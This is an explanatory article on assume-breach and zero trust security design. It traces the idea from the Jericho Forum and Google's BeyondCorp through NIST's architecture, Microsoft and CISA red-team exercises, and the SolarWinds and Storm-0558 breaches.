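# Assume breach and zero trust: designing computer security as if defenses had already failed

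## Why designers stopped trusting the internal network

Assume breach is the premise that an attacker is already inside a system, or soon will be, so its designers have to limit, detect and repair damage as well as try to prevent it. Zero trust is the principle that no user, device or program should be trusted because of its location on a network, and that the system should check every request for access. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with perimeter security, the older practice of guarding a network's boundary, mainly with firewalls (filters that block unwanted traffic), and largely trusting whatever is inside. The ideas took shape mostly in large companies in the 2000s and early 2010s, and have since spread to government networks and to plans for guarding the most valuable AI models.

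### What one stolen password opens

A hypothetical case shows the problem with perimeter security. A clerk at an insurance company types a password into a fake login page. That evening, the attacker who built the page uses the password to log in to the company's VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the office network from home. The password is a valid credential (proof of identity at login), so the VPN lets the attacker in, and the network then treats the attacker's laptop as an internal machine.

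The clerk's account holds nothing worth stealing, but it can open a shared folder that every employee can read. An old maintenance script in that folder contains the password for the backup service's account, which can log in to every server. On one server, an administrator has left a session open, and the server's memory holds the administrator's token, a signed pass that a system issues after a login so that the user does not have to retype a password for each service. The attacker copies the token, and other systems, including the customer database, accept it without further authentication.

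This progress from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. After the first evening the attacker never had to get past a firewall, and the activity on each machine looked like an employee's normal work. Least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, would have slowed the attacker down. A clerk doesn't need maintenance scripts, and a backup account needs to copy files but not to log in to any machine on the network. Perimeter security allows such limits but makes them easy to put off, because everyone who might abuse the access is supposed to be outside.

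In *BeyondCorp*, Google employees Ward and Beyer (2014) repeat the usual comparison of perimeter security to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge can go anywhere inside. They grant that this design works well enough as long as all employees work in buildings their company owns.

### The Jericho Forum and the dissolving perimeter

That condition was already failing ten years earlier. In 2004 a group of large organizations, including BP, Boeing, HSBC and the UK Cabinet Office, was meeting as the Jericho Forum, hosted by The Open Group, a standards body. *De-perimeterisation* (Simmonds, 2004), a set of slides, presented the group's case. Paul Simmonds ran information security at the chemicals company ICI, and his argument was at least as much about business as about attackers.

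Companies, Simmonds pointed out, now had connections to clients, suppliers, joint ventures and home workers, and could no longer sort people into staff and outsiders. Their firewalls had to let e-mail, web pages and encrypted traffic through, and most attacks could get in the same way. A single computer infected with Blaster, a worm that spread widely in 2003, was enough to cause trouble once it was inside the network. Opening a sales office in the traditional way was also expensive, requiring leased lines, routers and one to six months of work, whereas an office that relied on an ordinary internet connection could open in days. If Simmonds was right about the savings, businesses would keep making holes in their perimeters even if their security departments objected.

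The Jericho Forum later condensed its program into eleven "commandments". In the May 2007 version, the first is that protection should fit the asset at risk. The forum wrote that boundary firewalls may continue to provide basic protection, but individual systems and data will have to be able to protect themselves. The fifth commandment requires every device to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network, even the raw internet. Under the ninth, access to data should depend on attributes of the data itself. One way to do this is with encryption that travels with a file, so that a copy on another server stays as protected as the original.

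Many security professionals disliked the message. Rich Mogull, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, complained that the Forum was stating the obvious, since everyone in the trade knew the perimeter was full of holes, and that its early press releases had told people to drop their firewalls. The security writer Chris Hoff replied that this was not the Forum's message and that critics should read the commandments as a framework. Mogull then went through the commandments one by one and agreed with nearly all of them, but still held that "we'll always need a perimeter". His colleague Rothman (2010) argued more bluntly in *FireStarter* that the perimeter had plainly been changing but had not disappeared.

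Each side could find support in the Forum's own documents. Simmonds's list of what de-perimeterisation is not begins with "Simply removing your border security". Yet the third phase of the roadmap in the same slides, set for the "near future", is titled "No perimeter". By 2007 the commandments allowed for firewalls, and Hoff's reading fits them well. Bradner (2007), in a column for the trade paper Network World, held both views. He mocked "crustacean security", with its hard shell and tender inside, but advised readers to keep their firewalls and put some of them close to the servers.

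*The Jericho Forum*, a 2005 TaoSecurity blog post, raised a harder objection early on. If a company gives up its border controls and internal partitions and relies on each machine to protect itself, what stops a worm from spreading once one machine has failed? Even strong individual machines need barriers between them, but the Forum's critics and supporters were mostly arguing about the outer perimeter.

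### Kindervag and the name "zero trust"

In *No More Chewy Centers*, John Kindervag (2010), an analyst at the market research firm Forrester, proposed putting controls throughout the network. The title comes from an old saying in the trade that a network should be like an M&M, crunchy outside and soft inside. Kindervag called his alternative the Zero Trust Model and, in a note, credited the Jericho Forum with the ideas on which the model builds.

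Its main example is Philip Cummings, who worked in 1999 and 2000 on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the American credit bureaus. The job gave Cummings access to client passwords and subscription codes. A crime syndicate offered $60 for each credit report, and Cummings set up a laptop that let the syndicate download reports automatically. The downloads continued until 2002, two years after Cummings left the company. The credit bureaus never noticed them, but Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, did after reviewing its bills and hearing complaints from victims of identity theft. The US government estimated that the group stole about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses.

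The case is good evidence that an insider can do great harm, and that credentials can remain valid after the reason for issuing them has ended. It is weaker evidence against trusting the internal network, because nobody involved needed to move from machine to machine. The passwords belonged to clients, so closing Cummings's own account would not have been enough. Somebody had to change the passwords or check who was using them. Least privilege and monitoring address that problem, and a company could adopt both while keeping a trusted network.

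Kindervag's complaint about monitoring was that the profession lived by the motto "trust but verify" and did only the first half. The phrase comes from Ronald Reagan, who used it at the signing of a nuclear arms treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1987, and Kindervag notes that both men laughed. The treaty rested on inspection, with no trust involved. Companies had it backwards: they trusted employees by default and found checking too laborious. Kindervag therefore turned the motto into "verify and never trust", and built the model from three concepts:

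- Staff reach every resource securely wherever they are, which will often mean encrypting traffic inside the company as well as outside it.
- Users get the least privilege their work requires, and the company enforces the limit strictly.
- The company inspects and logs all traffic, internal traffic included. Logging alone is too passive to stop an attack under way.

The last of these partly answers the worm question, since traffic from an infected machine would be inspected on its way to the next one. It also conflicts with the first, because encrypted traffic can't be inspected without some way to decrypt it. Kindervag preferred to monitor the network because he judged that monitoring hundreds or thousands of applications one at a time would not scale. Google solved this differently, by making all requests pass through one gate.

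### Google after Operation Aurora

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reports that the company detected a sophisticated attack from China in mid-December 2009. The intruders stole intellectual property from Google and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

Histories of zero trust often present BeyondCorp, Google's replacement for its privileged internal network, as the direct result of a security incident. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* states this most plainly, but that web page appears to come from a vendor, not from Google. Google's own staff are less explicit. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the project to 2010 and explains it as a better way to give employees remote access. Ward and Beyer write that Google's experience had proved that trust in the internal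 network was misplaced, but they don't name an incident. The dates fit and the link is probably real, but mobile work and cloud services were also reasons for the change.

Google moved its internal applications onto the public internet and stopped giving users special access for being on its office network. A laptop in a Google building now joins a network that provides little beyond an internet connection, and its user has to pass the same checks as a colleague in a coffee shop.

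The design starts with a device inventory. Only machines that Google procures and manages can open internal applications, so the company has to know which machines it has and what condition each is in. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a database that draws on more than 15 sources and takes in about three million changes a day. Software uses these data to assign each device a trust tier. The top tiers may require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches and consistent records. A laptop that lacks a minor patch can lose access to some applications, one that lacks a critical patch may reach only the repair service, and a stolen one loses all access.

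Every managed computer also has a device certificate, a cryptographic credential that Google's systems can match to the inventory. The certificate does not grant access by itself. If someone installs it on a different machine, the inventory software detects the mismatch and lowers the trust tier.

People identify themselves separately, through a central login page. The page checks a password and a second factor, such as a code or a physical key, against a user database tied to Google's personnel records, then issues a short-lived token.

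The access proxy is an internet-facing gateway that sits in front of the applications and encrypts the connection. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy removes the user's credential before forwarding a request, so an application behind it cannot send the same credential back through the proxy. This makes lateral movement harder. The proxy also records requests in one place, which helps investigators after an incident.

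Finally, a component called the Access Control Engine applies the access rules to every request, and the proxy enforces its decision. (The US standards agency NIST later called these two roles the policy engine and the policy enforcement point.) Some rules apply to the whole company, such as one that bars devices in a low tier from submitting source code, and the owners of each application add their own. When a flaw was found in plugins shipped with the Chrome browser, Google wrote a rule that sent everyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions, and the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

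Ward and Beyer trace one request through the system. An engineer opens the code review tool, and the laptop presents its certificate to the proxy. Because the proxy has not yet identified the user, it redirects the engineer to a login page, and the engineer returns with a token. The access control engine then confirms that the user is in the engineering group and has a sufficient trust level, and that the device is managed, in good standing and at a sufficient trust level too. If any check fails, the engine denies the request. It repeats the checks on every later request.

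An attacker with the insurance clerk's stolen password could do little against this design, because they would have neither the second factor nor a managed laptop. An attacker who takes over the clerk's own laptop is much better placed, because it holds the certificate and, after the morning's login, a valid token. What they can reach then depends on how narrow the rules for clerks are.

### How Google moved its staff

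Google built the new, unprivileged network in its final form and moved devices across as they became ready, rather than tightening its old network server by server. To find out which devices were ready, engineers installed a small program on employees' machines that checked their traffic against the new network's rules. In logging mode, the program only recorded what the new network would have blocked. According to Ward and Beyer, a user became a candidate when more than 99.9 percent of their traffic over 30 days was acceptable. At 99.99 percent, the program began to block the rest, though the user could turn blocking off. After another 30 days without trouble, the device was considered ready to move.

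Web applications were the easy part of Google's migration. *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that once these were behind the proxy, an automatic process moved more than half of all devices within a year. Later the team went site by site, moving everyone by default except people whose jobs depended on software that still did not work with the new system. The groundwork took far longer. Google needed years to install the system that identifies devices when they join the network, and several more before data from the inventory could control it. The paper also describes Google as somewhat unique in its preference for browser-based tools, so a company with more old desktop software would probably move more slowly.

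The first big difficulty was incompatible software. Design programs relied on shared network drives, and other tools either contacted license servers using protocols the proxy did not support or could not present a certificate. Engineers built encrypted tunnels for many of these programs and granted temporary exceptions for others. Each exception had a named owner and an expiry date, which put pressure on whoever ran the outdated service.

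The inventory caused less expected problems. One data source identified a laptop by its asset number, another by its hard drive's serial number, and a third by its network address. Repair shops also swapped parts between machines. Typing errors at delivery could leave an employee without access. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of people out of applications they need. A worse failure could lock out the support staff who would have to fix it, so Google lets a very small group of maintainers restore an earlier, good version of the records.

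Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues (2017) recall in *BeyondCorp 5* that new hires kept asking for VPN access because every earlier employer had required it. Google added the subject to its orientation course and began warning people who had not needed VPN access for 45 days that they would lose it in a month. Employees also needed to know why requests were refused. The proxy served about 12 million "access denied" pages a day, and an experienced engineer might take several minutes to trace the cause of one. Google built a portal that tells users why a request failed, but it has to withhold some details that would also help an attacker.

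BeyondCorp eventually accounted for 0.3 percent of the issues that reached Google's support desk, down from 0.8 percent, according to Peck and colleagues. That is impressively low for a change of this size, but it measures disruption rather than security. On security, the engineers offer mostly their own judgment that Google is much better off, along with side benefits such as a higher share of patched machines and the discovery of services that everyone had thought long defunct.

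### Assume breach, zero trust and defense in depth

People often use these three terms interchangeably. Assume breach is a premise and does not prescribe any particular design. In December 2010, Fox News reported that Debora Plunkett, who was responsible for protecting national security information at the US National Security Agency, believed the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Even then, the trade publication eWeek called this old advice. The premise is a reason to keep good backups, to search for intruders who have set off no alarm, and to have staff attack their own company's systems for practice, as Microsoft does.

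Zero trust is the part of preparing for a breach that deals with access control. It is a set of rules for who may reach what, and no one gets access just for being on the network. A company can assume breach and prepare for it in other ways without rebuilding its access system as Google did.

Defense in depth is older than both assume breach and zero trust, and means layering defenses so that the failure of one is not fatal. Designers can follow it and still trust the internal network completely. Two firewalls in a row are defense in depth, but neither would stop an attacker who has a clerk's password. Simmonds's slides described de-perimeterisation as defense in depth, and nine months later TaoSecurity used defense in depth to argue against it. Both could do so because defense in depth doesn't specify what each layer should trust.

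## How access is checked and intrusions are rehearsed

By 2020 many companies were selling zero trust products without agreed terms to describe them. Rose, Borchert and colleagues wrote *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) to supply a neutral vocabulary. NIST published it as Special Publication 800-207, and the agency's later guide for builders, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, uses the same concepts.

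### The definition and the seven tenets

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for reducing uncertainty in access decisions. Each decision should cover a single request, grant the least privilege needed, and treat the network as already compromised. A correct password makes it more likely that the person typing is the employee but doesn't prove it, and Rose and colleagues accept that no system can remove this doubt. They use "zero trust architecture" to mean an organization's plan for applying these ideas. No vendor in their survey offered everything such a plan needs.

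The document lists seven tenets, which are easier to remember in groups:

- What to protect: every data source and computing service counts as a resource, including small devices that only send readings to a server (tenet 1). All communication gets the same protection, so a request from inside the building has to meet the same requirements as one from outside (tenet 2).
- How to decide: the organization grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs (tenet 3). Its policy takes into account the current state of the user, the software and the device, and possibly behavior and circumstances such as the time of day (tenet 4). The system checks identity and permission before it allows access, and keeps reassessing them afterwards (tenet 6).
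- What to know: the organization monitors the condition of every device it owns or admits (tenet 5). It also collects as much as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses this to improve its rules (tenet 7).

"Zero Trust Architecture" calls the tenets an ideal that an organization may not fully reach. Its definition refers to each request, but tenet 3 refers to each session and allows that the check on a user may have happened only "sometime recently". This spares staff repeated checks, but it can also let a thief keep using a copied token, at least until something triggers a new check. Google's BeyondCorp is stricter than the tenet requires because it repeats its checks on every request.

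### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk in a personnel department wants to open the employee database from a company laptop. A small program on the laptop, called the agent, sends the request to the policy administrator, the component that opens and closes connections. The policy administrator forwards the request to the policy engine for a decision. The engine looks up the clerk's permissions, compares the laptop's software and patches with the device records, checks the minimum requirements for access to the database, and may consult reports of current attacks. It then decides whether to allow access and logs the decision.

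If the engine approves, the policy administrator sends the agent and the gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a network address and a session key, and encrypted data begin to flow. The agent and gateway together form the policy enforcement point. The policy administrator can close the connection when the clerk finishes, the session times out or an alert comes in. If the engine refuses, the gateway blocks the connection, and the laptop may not even be able to detect that the database exists.

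The components exchange these instructions over a control plane, a channel logically separate from the data plane that carries the clerk's work. Ordinary laptops and servers have no direct access to the control plane, so an intruder on one of them cannot simply send the gateway an order to open.

Access is not checked again beyond the gateway. Rose and colleagues call the space behind it the "implicit trust zone" and compare it to an airport boarding area. Passengers pass through one security checkpoint and then mix with staff and aircrew. Everyone there is treated as trusted, because the checkpoint cannot apply further rules to people who have already gone through. At the insurance company with the stolen password, the VPN was the checkpoint and the entire internal network was the boarding area.

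Zero trust moves access checks closer to the resources they protect, so that the zone a person can reach after passing a check is as small as possible. The boarding pass check at an airport gate works this way, letting a traveler onto only one plane. Some zone always remains, though. For example, an employee database has no further defense against a person its gateway has let in.

### Four places to put the gate

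The document describes four deployment models, which differ mainly in how close the gate is to the resource and how much the organization knows about the device requesting access.

| Model | Where the gate sits | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device agent and gateway | An agent on each company device and a gateway in front of each resource | Each resource separately, from any device without an agent | Whatever a company laptop may open, if an intruder controls the laptop |
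| Enclave gateway | At the boundary of a group of resources, such as a data center | Older systems that cannot work with a gateway of their own | Resources inside the group, which the gateway may not protect individually; users may see some they have no right to open |
| Resource portal | At a single entrance, with nothing to install on the user's device | Resources that partners, or staff with personal devices, need to reach | The portal, which attackers can find and flood with traffic; infected devices, whose condition is visible only while they are connected |
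| Application sandbox | Around approved applications, which run sealed off from the rest of the device | Those applications, even on an infected machine | Flaws in the applications themselves; the rest of the device, which the organization may not be able to inspect |

An organization may use several of these at once. BeyondCorp resembles a portal in that its proxy faces the internet, but it accepts only machines in Google's inventory. The enclave gateway is the closest to traditional perimeter security, applied on a smaller scale, and an intruder who gets into the data center may find little to stop them from moving between servers.

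Only the sandbox is designed for the possibility that the user's own machine may be compromised. The enforcement point accepts requests from the approved applications and refuses those from any other program on the same laptop. However, the organization has to maintain and secure every sandboxed application, which may take more effort than monitoring devices would.

### Turning evidence into a decision

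NIST calls the policy engine's method of reaching a decision its trust algorithm. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and refuses any request that misses one. A score-based algorithm gives marks to each kind of evidence, weights them, and compares the total with a threshold. Rose and colleagues leave the weights to each organization, so the numbers here are only illustrative:

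score = 0.4 × identity + 0.3 × device + 0.2 × behavior + 0.1 × location

Each item gets a mark from 0 to 1, and the employee database opens only for an overall score above 0.85. The table shows how much each item contributes to that score after weighting.

| Request | Identity | Device | Behavior | Location | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk at the usual desk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Allowed |
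| Stolen password, unknown laptop, at night | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | Refused |
| Intruder on the clerk's laptop, 100 records in a day | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Refused |
| Intruder on the clerk's laptop, 25 records in a day | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | Allowed |
| Clerk working late from a hotel | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | Refused |

The request with the stolen password scores far below the threshold. No request from an unknown device can score more than 0.7, so the threshold in effect requires a known device.

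The engine can refuse the intruder who opens 100 records only if it keeps a history. The case is based on NIST's example of a personnel employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. What NIST calls a singular algorithm judges each request by itself, so it treats the hundredth record like the first, gives behavior full marks, and scores the intruder 1.0. A contextual algorithm also considers the account's recent activity and can raise an alert, but this requires storing that history for every user.

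An intruder who opens 25 records a day stays within the clerk's normal range and passes either kind of check. At that rate, copying 5,000 personnel files would take 200 working days. The check slows the theft but gives nobody a reason to look for it. Rose and colleagues write that a contextual algorithm can mitigate attacks that stay close to normal use, but all their examples involve attackers who stray from it, by opening far too many records or logging in during the middle of the night.

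The last row shows that a strict threshold can also refuse an honest user. The honest clerk in the hotel has the same score as the intruder with 100 records, and a threshold of 0.75 would admit both. NIST expects a "tuning" phase in which the system wrongly refuses some requests and administrators adjust the weights. The engine can also respond more mildly than by refusing, such as by asking for further proof of identity or letting the user read a file but not change it. The clerk could probably supply further proof, but asking for it would stop the intruder only if they could not supply it too.

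### The weaknesses NIST lists

The most serious weakness on NIST's list is the policy engine, along with the policy administrator. Together they control every gate, so an attacker who takes them over does not have to defeat any of the gates. An employee with the right to change the rules could do similar damage, through malice or by mistake. The document recommends configuring and monitoring both components carefully and logging every change for auditors to examine. These precautions are sensible but ordinary, and they work only if someone reads the log.

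Under zero trust, a thief who has both the credentials and the laptop of a personnel employee may still get into the employee database. Rose and colleagues concede this, so their claim elsewhere that zero trust "prevents" compromised accounts from moving laterally is too strong. They expect attackers to choose accounts for what the accounts can access, so someone who approves payments may be as attractive a target as an administrator. The tool in which a company writes its access rules shows which accounts have valuable access, so it is worth stealing, as are the stored traffic logs.

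If an outage makes the policy engine or the policy administrator unreachable, work can stop across the whole organization. An operating error at a cloud provider is enough to cause this. Encrypting everything also hides traffic from the defenders, who may only be able to record which machines communicated and when. Kindervag's model already contained this conflict between encrypting traffic and inspecting it. NIST suggests that machine learning could help sort the traffic that defenders can't read.

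Software agents that manage security for an organization are another concern. They may log in with a simple key where a human would need a second factor, and an attacker might trick one into granting access. In 2020, how such programs should identify themselves was considered an open issue.

An appendix concludes that the market was not yet mature enough for widespread adoption of zero trust. It also lists subjects that need research, including what a successful compromise looks like in an organization that has adopted zero trust.

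### Microsoft's red, blue and green teams

Staging a compromise is one way to learn what a successful one looks like. Microsoft does this as part of its Assume Breach strategy, which it dates to 2009 on its Azure blog.

The red team consists of full-time employees who use the methods of real adversaries. According to Microsoft, they attack the live systems behind its cloud services without warning the engineers and operators of those systems. The blue team has to gather the evidence the intruders leave, recognize it as a sign of compromise, alert the engineers responsible, and work out how far the intrusion has spread. It then plans how to contain or evict the intruders, carries out the plan, and restores the systems.

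John Walton, then principal security manager for Office 365, described the rules of Microsoft's wargames at a conference in Sydney. According to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, nobody tells the defenders, or blue team, whether an intruder is a colleague or a criminal, so they treat every attack as real until they can attribute it to the red team. If the red team goes unnoticed for too long, it deliberately triggers a response so the defenders still get practice.

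After an exercise, both teams tell each other everything. Walton compared lists of what the red team had attacked and what the blue team had found, and made the difference the first thing to fix. The next exercise retests the repaired flaws, according to Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing*. Between exercises, an automated tool runs predefined attacks in selected parts of Microsoft 365, and the blue team checks whether its monitoring responds correctly.

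Repairing flaws one at a time does little good if developers keep making the same mistake. In 2016 Microsoft added a green team, which tries to find and remove the common cause of a whole class of flaws. Microsoft gives the example of passwords and keys that developers leave in program code, like the backup password in the insurance company's maintenance script. The company already required its developers to keep such secrets in a protected store, but a program needed its own credential to open the store, plus the code to use it. The green team helped build a software library that removed this step. The library uses the developer's own login during development and an identity that the cloud service manages once the program is running. Other developers downloaded it more than a million times in a year.

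Walton's measures were all average times: how long the red team takes to seize its target ("mean time to pwnage", in hackers' slang), how long the blue team takes to detect the attack, and how long recovery takes. The goal was to recover within hours, or days at most. Speed matters because attackers notice when defenders start to respond, and then either leave and come back later or install more back doors. iTnews reports the goal but no results. Almost everything known about the program comes from Microsoft. The exercises did not prevent the Storm-0558 intrusion into the company in 2023.

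Red teams that attack live systems holding other people's data need limits. Microsoft states that its red team does not deliberately target customers' data, applications or tenants (a tenant is one customer's walled-off share of the cloud). The word "deliberately" presumably allows for accidents. The team does try to break through the walls between tenants, but it uses Microsoft's own tenants for this, and it practices stealing data with internal or fake files. Walton added that the company runs background checks on red team members and records all their activities, since a dishonest member would be an unusually dangerous insider.

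### What rehearsals find

Craig Nelson, who leads the Microsoft Red Team, compares a cloud service to a bank. Design reviewers test the vault, but a robber also has to get past the doors and alarms, learn the staff's routines and escape with the money. The red team rehearses all of these steps. In The BlueHat Podcast's *Craig Nelson on Simulating Attacks with Microsoft's Red Team* (2024), Nelson also warned against relying too much on red teaming. By the time a red team finds a flaw, the deployed service is already at risk, and the repair costs more than it would have at the design stage.

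In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *The Art and Science of Microsoft's Red Team* (2025), Nelson describes an operation called "Crashers" from many years earlier, in which the red team tried to get into a Microsoft building. The team took over the security cameras, bought hand scanners of the same model as the building's, and spent months preparing false data for the entry system. When a team member put her hand on the scanner, the false data caused an error. The guard saw the error on the screen, assumed the equipment was faulty, and opened a side door meant for emergencies.

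The electronic check had never approved her. A review of the access rules would have found nothing wrong, because no rule covered a guard letting someone in out of politeness when the screen was broken. But engineers investigating the error realized within hours that there had been an intruder, and Microsoft changed much of its physical security as a result.

Rehearsals also show whether defenders notice an intrusion. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a red team exercise in which requests for a second login factor kept its team out of one sensitive system. But the organization never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. In a later program, CISA simulates long campaigns by foreign states without advance notice and measures how long an intruder could remain on the network.

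In August 2026, CISA reported on simultaneous exercises at two organizations, the closest thing to a controlled comparison. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that CISA's teams used comparable techniques against both. The first organization, a government services body, did not detect the intrusion. Its analysts were receiving thousands of false alarms, and when they examined alerts from the real intrusion, they could not tell who owned the affected system and marked those alerts as false too. The red team was reading the analysts' email to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

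The second organization, a water utility, isolated the affected machines within minutes, so CISA's team had to switch to an "assume breach" exercise, which to testers means starting from access that the organization provides. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security information body, called the results encouraging. That is fair to the defenders, but the red team later gained full control of the network.

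In their cloud systems, both organizations also applied access policies to people's identities but not to the identities that programs use. In both, the red team used this gap to read email across the organization. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) adds that CISA's red team has never seen an organization use the feature that would close the gap.

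## What mandates, costs and real breaches show

The breach that did most to turn zero trust into US government policy began with a software update.

### SolarWinds

In March 2020 the Texas company SolarWinds began sending customers an update to Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their networks. Intruders had broken into the system that turns SolarWinds's source code into finished software and added a back door to the update. SolarWinds signed the update with its own certificate as usual, so customers' machines accepted it as genuine. The US government later attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

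The back door waited up to two weeks and then contacted a server that the intruders controlled. About 18,000 customers had received the update, but the intruders pursued only a small share of them. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said the intruders had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Inside some of these networks, the intruders moved from machine to machine until they reached the server that issues login tokens. That server signs each token with a secret key, and cloud services such as email accept any token whose signature is valid. With a stolen key, the intruders could sign their own tokens in any user's name. They didn't need the user's password or second factor, because users receive a token after passing those checks. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign in December 2020 after its staff asked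 an employee about a second phone registered to the employee's account, and the employee knew nothing about it.

Zero trust would not have caught the first step. The update came from a legitimate supplier with a valid signature, and a policy engine that rates up-to-date devices as more trustworthy would probably have raised a server's rating for installing it.

The malware's connection to the intruders' server was easier to block. CISA later told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall stopping Orion servers from connecting to the internet would have neutralized the malware, and that some organizations had avoided further harm this way. Applying least privilege to servers would have the same effect, but so would a well-configured traditional firewall.

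Tighter access rules would have slowed lateral movement, but only up to a point, because a program that monitors a whole network needs access to much of it. Most zero trust controls would not have stopped the forged tokens, because access checks verify a token's signature and these signatures were valid.

### The federal mandate

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021 in response to SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and other attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Colonial had shut down a major fuel pipeline days earlier, after criminals got in through an old VPN account with no second login factor. The order required agencies to plan a move to zero trust, encrypt their data and improve their logs. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate major incidents.

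The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, turned the order into specific duties. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), usually called M-22-09, gave agencies until September 30, 2024, the end of fiscal year 2024, to carry them out. Its requirements follow the five pillars of a CISA maturity model.

| Pillar | Main requirements of M-22-09 |
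|---|---|
| Identity | Staff log in through a central system with a phishing-resistant second factor, and access decisions also use at least one fact about the device |
| Devices | The agency has a complete inventory, and detection software on its machines |
| Networks | The agency encrypts web traffic and address lookups internally too, and plans how to split its network into isolated parts |
| Applications | The agency treats every application as if it were on the public internet, and brings in outside testers |
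| Data | The agency labels sensitive documents, keeps central logs, and records attempts to decrypt data held in the cloud |

"Phishing-resistant" excludes codes sent by text message and prompts on a phone, because a fake login page can trick a user into giving up the code or approving the prompt. A security key or a federal identity card works only with the genuine site. M-22-09 also ended the rules that made staff change passwords regularly and use special characters, because these rules had long led to weaker passwords.

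Perhaps the boldest requirement was that each agency make at least one internal system of moderate sensitivity fully usable over the public internet within a year, without a VPN. This forced agencies to find out early whether their access checks could work without a network perimeter.

The rule on cloud data applies the assume-breach principle directly. It requires a separate system to record each attempt to decrypt data, even if an intruder controls an application and can decrypt everything the application holds.

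CISA's model adds three themes that apply to every pillar: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. Since 2023 it has had four stages for each pillar: traditional, initial, advanced and optimal. For identity, a traditional agency may still rely on passwords. An initial one adds a second factor, an advanced one makes it phishing-resistant, and an optimal one keeps verifying users after they log in.

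### Storm-0558

In 2023 another group of intruders forged tokens, this time with a Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the operation to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook mail. It replaced such keys manually and infrequently, then stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a large cloud outage. The 2016 key was due for retirement in March 2021 but stayed valid, and no automatic system alerted staff to its age.

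How Storm-0558 got the key is still unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that any dump contained the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

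Microsoft believes this intrusion is linked to an earlier one, though it has no direct evidence. Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks in 2020 and gave one of its engineers corporate credentials without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. In 2021 the group copied a token from the device and used it to enter Microsoft's network.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer mail. But Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that told them apart, so business email accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. This flaw let Storm-0558 use the key to access essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

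From May 2023 the group used that access selectively, reading mail at 22 organizations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid for a premium license that included a log of all mailbox access, and its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged programs reading mail in unusual ways. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the alerts of June 16 could have been normal activity. The analysts investigated anyway and called Microsoft the same day.

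Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. It did not establish until June 26 that someone was signing tokens with Microsoft's own key. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it had been breached, and could not examine what had happened earlier because it had not bought the premium logs. British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because they were following the wrong theory.

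The Board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Besides the lost key, it cited Microsoft's lack of protections that other cloud companies had, the fact that a customer rather than Microsoft discovered the theft, and a false explanation that Microsoft left public for months. In January 2024, while the review was under way, Microsoft disclosed that Russia's SVR had entered its corporate email after guessing the password of an old test account with no second factor, a kind of weakness that zero trust does address.

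### Trust moves to the signing key

In both the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 breaches, access checks accepted forged tokens because they were signed with genuine keys. In Storm-0558, a flaw in Microsoft's software also let a consumer key open business email. In practice, a system that ignores network location relies more on its identity system and the keys that sign its tokens. M-22-09 increases this dependence by telling agencies to use as few login systems as practical. This has benefits, such as letting an agency close all of a departing employee's accounts at once, but a thief who gets the signing key for a central login system can impersonate everyone who uses it.

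The Board recommended several ways to limit what one key can do, all of which at least one major cloud company already used:

- The provider records every token it issues and checks this record when someone presents a token. A forged token has no entry. This does not work for outside services that rely on the provider's logins.
- The provider replaces keys automatically and often, for example every month, so that a stolen one soon expires.
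- Each customer has a separate key. Microsoft's single key signed tokens for all its consumer accounts.
- Keys stay in isolated hardware, and the provider logs every access to them.

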